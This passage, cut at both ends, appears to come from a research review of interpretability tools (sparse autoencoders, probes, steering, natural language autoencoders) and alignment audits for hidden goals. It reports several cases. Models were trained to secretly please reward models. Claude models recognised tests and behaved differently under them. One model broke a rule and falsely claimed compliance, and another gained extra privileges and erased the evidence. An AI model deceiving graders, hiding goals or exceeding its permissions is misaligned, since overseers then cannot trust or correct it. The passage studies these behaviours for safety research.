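| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, but models are trained to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage.

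The SAE did much better at detection when the researchers chose latents by how well they separated the examples, so the dictionary often contained a suitable latent that choosing by label had missed. Steering did not improve. The linear probe had an even larger gap between the two tasks, with nearly the best score for detection and one of the worst for steering. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept may therefore have little influence on what the model writes.

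Counting words, without access to the model's activations, detected concepts almost as well as the best methods, so much of the detection test depends on which words appear in a text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels are often skewed towards concepts tied to particular tokens and miss more abstract ones, which they say at least partly explains the SAEs' poor results. This is direct evidence of a bias towards easily interpreted structure, but the bias comes from the labelling and not necessarily from the SAE.

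Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show how much the labels matter. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through the SAEs and matched latents to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They then removed latents with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. Prompting still worked better, but on several forums steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 on Gemma 2 9B in the earlier study.

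This is only a partial reversal, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best-matched latents while Wu and colleagues sampled from the whole list. The new pipeline also ignores tags with fewer than 50 posts. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this may favour popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned. Their results show that SAEs can steer well towards some common subjects, but provide little evidence about rare ones.

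### Whether a label predicts an effect

After labelling a latent from its top examples, researchers often strengthen it and expect the output to contain more of what the label describes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that this often fails. Latents steer well when their effect on the output matches the words associated with them, but poorly when they merely respond to those words, even if they look relevant.

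Suppose two latents are always active together, but the later layers use only one of them. Both predict the behaviour equally well, but removing the unused one changes nothing. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observing a model's activations on ordinary text does not in general determine what an intervention will do.

Their example uses Gemma 2 9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that one discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. Linear probes correctly predicted the direction of a removal's effect in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases,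 which is worse than guessing, probably because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect for latents that are inactive there. The model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, gave the right direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Gradients take little compute for anyone with full access to the model, so researchers can avoid much of this problem.

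If a clear description meant good control, SAEs with higher interpretability scores should also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, ranked them on both measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers then selected the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions. These steered about 53 per cent better than latents chosen by the best earlier method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. Choosing an SAE for its clear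 labels therefore gives little indication of whether it can control the model, although clear latents are not necessarily weak at steering.

A label can also be accurate at one steering strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in a small Qwen model whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of its answers about its identity. Strengthening the latent sharply removed them entirely, although the label suggests it would add more. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A search of the 50 top-ranked latents found no other coherent switch in voice, but this does not show that such switches are rare, because this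 model's writing had already degraded at the strengths needed to change its voice.

The same experiments showed that testing latents one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppressing any one of three related latents left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three filled them with placeholder text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that, in some settings, output passed the usual checks for garbled text even though its vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Earlier steering studies that relied on such checks may have missed some of the damage.

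### How often steering works

The scoring rule of Wu and colleagues gives at least 1 to any response without a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency. Responses steered with SAE latents averaged 0.165, so at least 83 per cent of them got a zero on at least one of the three. The figure is at least 76 per cent for difference-of-means vectors and at least 10 per cent for prompting. Stronger steering does not solve the problem, because it made the model worse at following instructions with every steering method.

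Effects also vary between inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which the same intervention worked on some inputs and failed or had unintended effects on others. Suppose a vector raises the chance of an honest answer by 30 percentage points on 70 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other 30 per cent. The average would still be a gain of 15 points, which would look like success. Lee and colleagues also describe a latent for refusing requests that was found in conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

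In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 to repeat Anthropic's well-known demonstrations. They reproduced the basic results, but steering depended heavily on layer, strength and context, and they had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. Anyone who has seen only the successful demonstrations is likely to overestimate how reliable the method is.

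Researchers are starting to predict which latents will work for steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the directions of a latent's neighbours partly predict how strongly one has to steer with it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests selecting latents that resemble a probe's direction as well as those with the highest statistical scores.

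### A benchmark that word lists could pass

Positive results need the same scrutiny. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a prominent early example of a useful application of SAEs. A person inspects the SAE latents a classifier relies on and switches off those that should not matter for the task. The team trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. It was only 63 per cent accurate on balanced data. After they switched off 55 latents and briefly retrained it, accuracy rose to 93 per cent, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

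Critics later repeated the experiment on the same small Pythia model. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE placed directly after the embeddings, before the model combines information from different tokens. Latents there can respond only to particular tokens, such as "she". The critics compared several versions, without the retraining step in the first three:

| What they removed | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
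|---|---|---|
| All 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 latents after the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 latents | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words, with no SAE at all | 93.7% | 89.2% |

In the last version, they deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on an earlier layer. Accuracy was 86.5 per cent with the layer Marks and colleagues had used.

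The critics concluded that this test was too easy to show that SHIFT is a good method, not that the method is bad. An SAE that had learned only individual words would have passed. For safety, a researcher might need to distinguish doing what a person wants from doing what looks good to that person, and no list of words can do that. Researchers who relied on tests like this one could mistake progress in detecting words for progress in detecting goals.

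### Signs of a tilt towards simple concepts

Some of the task results suggest that SAEs handle simple concepts better than subtle ones. Smith and colleagues observe that the SAE probes in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues did better on simple tasks with one highly relevant latent, and that the few clear successes of SAEs tend to involve easy concepts. In one of these successes, SAEs beat simpler methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns that is easy to recognise.

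Subtle tasks may be harder for every method, but that cannot explain the result on harmful requests, because a linear probe solved that task almost perfectly. The evidence lacks a comparison of simple and subtle concepts that the model relies on equally. The living-room latent and the unreliable steering vectors mostly show that the tools have limited value. In these cases the tools fail on concepts that anyone can describe, so the failures are not evidence of a bias toward legible structure.

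The main comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods also used models with at most 9 billion parameters and either public SAEs or versions that researchers had trained further. A larger model or a better SAE could raise or lower the scores.

### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs can object that most of these tests specify the concept in advance, which removes the main advantage of SAEs. Wu and colleagues make this point themselves and regard the two approaches as complementary. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues are hopeful about using SAEs to investigate unexplained behaviour, because SAEs make it easier to find unanticipated features.

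In an early version of their own data, for example, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe outperformed the SAE on data that the SAE had helped improve. The researchers are not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

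Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries in two datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, they noticed through a latent for punctuation that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known set of sentences labelled for grammar, many of the labels conflicted with a latent for ungrammatical text. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25 per cent of the labels were wrong, and on those sentences the latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels.

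But the researchers could also find both problems without an SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it was most active, and found mostly punctuation. An SAE may still have an advantage because it can list several differences between two groups separately, while a probe combines everything that separates them into one direction.

These discoveries concern flaws in data sets, which are easier to confirm than a hidden process in a model. An SAE can also reveal only what it has learned. A missing latent leads to a poor score in a test with known answers, but nobody notices it in open-ended exploration. Detection bias could therefore do the most harm in exploration, the job SAEs seem best suited to. A proper test of the defence requires investigators who do not know what they are looking for and an organiser who knows what is there to find, as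 in audits of models with planted goals.

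## Audits of models for hidden goals and unspoken reasoning

An alignment audit checks whether a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend. In some audits, researchers plant a goal in a model and give the model to investigators who do not know the goal. In others, a company examines a new model before release, and nobody knows the right answer.

### A goal planted in a model

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the programs AI companies use during training to score a chatbot's answers. A reward model can have quirks, and a chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, report that Marks's team first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences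 that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The team used the other five to check whether it had learned to please reward models in general or had only learned 47 separate habits.

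Four human teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all identified the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

The training data helped greatly because the fictitious documents in it nearly stated the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let AI agents search the part of the data that contained these documents, the agents often typed "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later stages of training did worse because they spent most of their time searching the later data.

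Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have helped in much the same way. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and data search were key to winning the game. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents in that project succeeded with an SAE trained on the fictitious documents and failed with one trained on text without them. The first SAE may have been little more than an indirect way to search for incriminating text. A goal that a real model learned from thousands of scattered examples might not be stated in any document.

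A replication gives some reason for optimism. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a public SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They looked at the 20 latents most active at the start of the model's replies. One of these was also active wherever the model exploited a quirk, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending a film for no reason. Attempts to extract the goal through conversation almost always failed. However, on ordinary text the latent is active mainly for chemistry and technology, so its label would be unlikely to suggest reward models. The researchers knew what they had planted, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that did not.

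### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from test recognition

Simple linear tools have had more success with a behaviour that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model wrote more and more often that it was being tested, and that it rarely misbehaved when it wrote this. If the model also recognised tests without mentioning them, its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to real use.

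Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the company investigated this. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, latents for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had grown most. The researchers selected ten latents that might be involved in recognising tests. They also made four vectors by subtraction, such as the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation for "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction at every token and measured how often it took harmful actions in three sets of tests:

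| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Harmful actions | Harmful actions when steered | Harmful actions by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The first row uses 100 prompts and the second uses 50. On the tempting scenarios, steering away from ten random latents at the same strength produced no harmful actions, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the effect. But the 8 to 9 per cent figure is the highest among 14 vectors, and most gave between 0 and 5 per cent. If all 14 had a true rate of 4 per cent and their results were independent, the chance of at least one reaching 8 out of 100 would be about even.

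Anthropic could not rule out that some of the vectors mixed test recognition with ethical concerns, in which case steering would have weakened both. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, whereas the unsteered model usually discussed this even when it misbehaved. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, the activity of four of the latents only weakly predicted misbehaviour. The directions can influence behaviour, but they explain little of why the model misbehaves on some occasions and not others.

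Still, recognising a test is clearly safety-relevant computation, and both an SAE and a plain difference of activations detected it. This counts against the view that linear tools find only harmless concepts. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that test recognition partly explained its low rates of deception. Steering gave a rough idea of how large this effect might be.

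The model often mentioned tests explicitly, which gave the researchers a strong hint about what to look for. They had no such hint about deception. When they compared the two versions, they found no latents for deception or secrecy, a result Anthropic calls far from conclusive. They would also have found none if the SAE had failed to learn a latent for some rare deceptive process.

### Latents labelled "deception"

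In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for such latents in models that were known to be saying false things. They gave 38 models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly led one side. When the other players demanded to know its allegiance, lying gave it the best chance of winning, and every model lied at least once.

In SAEs for Google's Gemma models, latents with labels such as "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy, was reliably active. The researchers then used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to strengthen or weaken more than 100 latents related to deception. None of these changes stopped the model from lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas.

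This fits the distinction Templeton and colleagues drew between knowing about lies and telling them, since a model can lie about its side in a short sentence that doesn't mention deception. The SAE could therefore have a latent for lying that its label doesn't identify. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not train a probe on the same lies, which could have shown whether the activations contained a linear signal that the labels missed. They call their results preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models. A lie in a game that rewards lying may also be more like writing dialogue for a character than like misleading a user.

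In a second experiment, they used SAE latents without relying on labels and could separate cases where a model carried out insider trades from cases where it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so these latents may have reflected subject matter rather than dishonesty.

A probe avoids the problem of labels, but it has to work on lies unlike those in its training data. Some results on small models are encouraging. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer from one kind of factual statement to another, though a shared template may have made this easy. It also describes a detector based on the "rank" of a model's activations, roughly the number of dimensions they occupy. The activations had a higher rank for every lie the model made up than for its truthful counterpart. The rank rose further when the researchers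 told the model to conceal the lie, but that instruction also made the prompt longer, which can raise the rank by itself. These short statements are very different from a model's attempts to mislead its developers over a task of several hours.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study, and it needs neither a list of properties nor labels for thousands of latents.

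The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its estimates more accurate. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the FVU used for SAEs, so higher is better.

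This score does not require readable English, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

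Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the fictitious documents, and gave these tools to AI agents auditing the model with the planted goal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the goal in 12 to 15 per cent of audits. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented exploiting reward models.

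An NLA therefore improved the audits, although at least 85 per cent of them still failed. The results also depended on the choice of layer. When an NLA was trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, its output often mentioned particular habits but never the reward models behind them. The verbaliser also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the planted model, which had already been trained on the fictitious documents. This advantage is legitimate, since a company could do the same with any model it wanted to audit.

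### What Anthropic found in its own models

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions of one such conversation mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the user had written anything that pointed to Russia. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples.

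The finding was correct, but the NLA may not have been necessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the odd behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for the five likeliest causes. The correct cause was among the first three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts. The models also did well on the three other cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a behaviour. An NLA could still help an investigator choose between guesses, if its descriptions are reliable enough.

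A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to deception. In a training task, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. The NLA descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions another case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented this as an attempt to avoid detection.

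The largest investigation looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, it declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports similar signs in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, in which the model never mentioned a test, and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

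Nobody can check directly whether the model had recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect recognition. Steering the model towards test recognition raised the NLA's figure in all six tests, and steering it away lowered the figure. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the figure or left it unchanged. These results make it likely that the NLA was tracking something real.

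The percentages themselves are less informative, because the researchers counted a run if any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test. If each description had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so by mistake, about 5 per cent of runs would be counted by accident, or 39 per cent with 500 descriptions per run. Sampling can also miss relevant passages. In the blackmail test, the NLA indicated recognition less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because few of the 50 samples came from the sentences in which it did so. The researchers therefore recommend using the percentages only to compare tests.

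### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often contain false statements, and that these did not become rarer with training. One description said that a passage included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not there. Statements about the theme of a text were more reliable than specific details, and a statement that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers read descriptions for their themes and try to confirm anything important by other means.

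The scoring method may be part of the reason. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that training rewards a description for resembling one activation but never for ruling out a false account of it. To test this, Denamganaï used the reconstructor of a publicly released NLA to choose between two accounts by selecting the one whose reconstruction was closer to the true activation. This method selected the right account in all 320 comparisons with accounts taken from other conversations. When the other account was a copy of the right one with one claim falsified, the method was correct only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

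This test covered claims about the conversation, which a person can check by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and small differences between them can matter a lot. For example, "the model is trying to mislead the grader" and "the model is worried about misleading the grader" share most of their words and might produce similar reconstructions.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also covers only claims that the other model can verify, so it may do less to reduce false claims about hidden reasoning.

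### Whether sentences widen the view

NLAs can reveal things that a model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. In principle, an NLA's verbaliser could also read information that is not stored as directions and that a linear probe or an SAE would miss.

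But an NLA's training still rewards variance explained. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, so it could omit several features that each account for about 5 per cent, as the hard feature did in Lampinen and colleagues' small network. Bazzani and Mossing found signs of such omissions. They tested how often the descriptions revealed a book's period, or a plausible method for a mathematics problem that Qwen had to solve without writing out its reasoning. They found that both scores rose during the first 100 steps of training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that contributes more to reconstruction.

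An NLA's bias probably differs somewhat from an SAE's. An SAE has to reserve a latent for each feature, so it tends to drop rare ones. An NLA can describe a rare feature in ordinary words whenever it appears, but is more likely to omit a faint one. An NLA would therefore improve on an SAE for detecting a deceptive plan that occurs once in a million tokens but dominates the activation when it does, though not for detecting one that slightly affects every answer.

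A reward based on behaviour might reduce this problem. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reproducing a model's activations did not always reproduce its later behaviour, and that training to match the model's outputs worked better.

NLAs are also biased towards what language can express. A model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to some trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even though tools that analyse its activations directly can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a possible blind spot but say it has not yet been an obstacle in their audits. The preparatory training may narrow the descriptions further. To create examples for it, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features most important for predicting the next words, and such a list could easily omit a hidden goal. They acknowledge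 that this method introduced unknown biases.

### Asking a model about activations

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. As with probes, a researcher must first think of the question. The question can also suggest the answer, so an oracle's "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of the subject in an NLA description. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

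Oracles have nevertheless done well against planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent audit them with various tools. The agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded about 37 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which raised this to over 50 per cent, had another model write a wide range of prompts and collected the responses, without looking inside the audited model.

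Activation oracles were the best of the tools that use a model's internals. In one group of models, they raised the success rate for detecting hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent. SAEs helped less, but they also succeeded with this behaviour, because latents for regulation and AI oversight were unusually active. By contrast, varied prompts exposed a model that gave excessive praise only to Anthropic's researchers. These two cases are consistent with a tilt towards behaviours that have an obvious topic, but they are too few to establish one.

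A failed audit also doesn't prove that the tool missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the tools' outputs separately and found that some contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour, but the agent used the tool too little or failed to recognise the relevant evidence. A researcher who counted only successful audits would mistake these failures by the agent for detection bias in the tools.

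### Planted goals and natural ones

How researchers plant a behaviour has a large effect on how easy it is to find. In the same study, models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compared models' weights before and after a behaviour was planted, and found that the changes responsible for the behaviour were concentrated in a few directions. Someone who has both versions of a model can therefore isolate those changes with a simple method. A goal that developed gradually over a whole training run might not produce such concentrated changes, and there might be no earlier version without the goal to compare against.

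Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent look for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to see which edits changed the response. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts.

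The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. For nearly 1,300 such questions about Gemma, they compared its predictions from the conversation alone with predictions that also drew on an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools helped, and across a range of settings they changed the AUC by −0.012 to +0.004.

A likely reason is that a planted behaviour introduces a concept unrelated to the prompt. If the concept of reward models is active in a model when someone asks for an omelette recipe, it stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it. The names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so an investigator learns nothing new when a tool reports them. The investigator needs to know that the names caused the error, but the NLA's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that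 mattered.

The success of NLAs on the planted goal is weaker evidence than it first appears that these tools would find a natural hidden goal, because the same kind of tool gave no advantage when the cause was ordinary. That result does not settle the question, because Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that someone could explain by editing the prompt, and they excluded steering, the method behind the main result on Sonnet 4.5. A natural hidden goal might well involve concepts foreign to the prompt, as the planted one did.

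Investigators in these exercises also usually know that there is something to find. In a real audit, they have to be able to conclude that a model is safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real audit by including two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

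## What researchers choose to study, and why

Evidence of topic bias has to come from what people choose to work on. Geneticists have gathered some of the best, because they have a nearly complete list of human genes and can count the papers on each one.

### Counting the papers on each gene

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined data from 36 sources to find out why scientists study some human genes far more than others. They trained a program to predict how many papers a gene had from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological properties. On genes outside the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only 15 of the properties, the correlation was still 0.61. Other scientists had already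 suspected that all 15, which include the gene's length and the amount of its protein in a common laboratory cell line, affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

Past attention to a gene also mattered. The 16 per cent of genes that had appeared in the literature by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of it in 2015. When the researchers added the number of papers on related genes in other species to the program's inputs, the correlation rose to 0.87.

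This can do harm because the popular genes are only to some extent the important ones. The most studied genes were about three to five times as likely to be sensitive to damaging mutations, or to have a statistical link to a human trait, but the gap in average attention between the most and least studied genes was 13-fold. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health followed a similar pattern. The program predicted which genes received more money with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 when it used only known links between genes and diseases.

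The 13-fold gap doesn't prove that attention is out of proportion, since a gene that is five times as likely to matter might deserve more than five times the work. Ease and importance are also hard to separate, because four of the 15 properties describe how sensitive a gene is to mutations, which Stoeger and colleagues also treat as a sign of importance. Families of closely related genes give a cleaner comparison. The first member, such as AKT1, tends to have more papers than the second, such as AKT2, which is hard to explain by importance alone.

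Better instruments do not seem to correct the imbalance in which genes get studied. Modern experiments can measure nearly every gene at once, and neglected genes often turn up among the hits, but *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that researchers drop these genes when they summarise and write up their results. According to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, researchers kept ignoring genes that genome-wide data linked to COVID-19 unless those genes had already been studied more than others, though nobody yet knew how much each gene mattered to the disease. Similarly, researchers with a tool that detected more of a language model's computation might still write about the same few kinds of feature.

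### What a similar count would need

Repeating the exercise for interpretability would require sorting papers by method and by the behaviour they examine. It would also require an independent estimate of importance, which the field still lacks. Geneticists can get such an estimate from biology. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, for instance, looks for neglected genes in the brain and uses the pattern and level of each gene's activity there as a sign of its importance.

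Staffing estimates are a rough guide to what researchers study. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff apply light tools, such as steering and probing, to concrete safety problems. The group is loosely defined, and the names listed under it include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. More importantly, the estimate groups people by approach, so it doesn't show how many of them study deception and how many study something easier.

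Even researchers at the centre of the field are unsure how its effort is distributed. Nanda and colleagues say they find it hard to tell whether too many researchers are trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

### A behaviour chosen for its simplicity

Without a count of researchers' choices, the best evidence comes from researchers who state their reasons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues study an effect they call harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but it often picks the wrong answer if the user first suggests a harmful use for the information. Goel and colleagues wanted to know how models withhold information, and they considered this a useful case because it is simple. Each question has two options and one right answer, so the behaviour is easy to score, and the model makes its choice at a single point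 in the text.

The model answered all 129 questions correctly without the harmful statements. With them, it answered only 62 correctly (48.1 per cent), when guessing would give about 50 per cent. The researchers looked for the cause using latents from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once.

A latent that marks correct answers was still more active on the right answer in about 93 per cent of cases, so the harmful statement didn't seem to have changed which answer the model treated as true. But the attention heads that normally copy the right answer forward no longer attended to it reliably. The interference therefore had to happen within attention, rather than in a late step that reversed a correct choice.

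An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which determines how much information it copies from that token. If features are directions, the score breaks down into a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ mᵢⱼ bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the token where the model is about to answer, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier token, and mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head couples the two. In the heads that select answers, a latent for needing an answer couples positively with the latent for correct answers. Under harm pressure, a latent for refusing and redirecting also becomes active, and it couples negatively with latents for harmful content, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. If the right answer scores 3 from the first pair and −4 from the second, its total of −1 is lower than the 0 of a harmless-looking wrong answer. When the researchers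 weakened the refusal latent, accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

This is a respectable result for the standard tools. The argument from linear architecture does not apply to how attention heads select tokens, but the latents still helped locate the cause.

It is less clear what kind of withholding the study explains. A model that always picked the wrong option would score zero, and a user could recover every answer by choosing the other option. Random answers would hide the information better, so an accuracy near 50 per cent could reflect either perfect concealment or confusion. The mechanism looks more like confusion, because two influences compete and leave both options with similar attention scores.

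The account is also incomplete. Weakening the harm latent on the right answer did not reliably undo the effect, although strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Some of the activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct also interacted with the refusal latent, in ways Goel and colleagues have not fully worked out. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings presented at a lab meeting.

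In an open conversation, a model can withhold information by refusing, staying vague or leaving out one step of a procedure. It may not make that choice at any single token, and there may be no accuracy score for researchers to restore. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, so the mechanism may extend beyond quizzes. But in all these cases the model withholds information from a user for reasons its developers would mostly endorse, and a model that misled its developers might do so quite differently.

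It was sensible to start with the simple case, questions with two possible answers. Researchers would introduce topic bias if they kept choosing such questions and treated the results as describing withholding in general.

### Two laboratories change course

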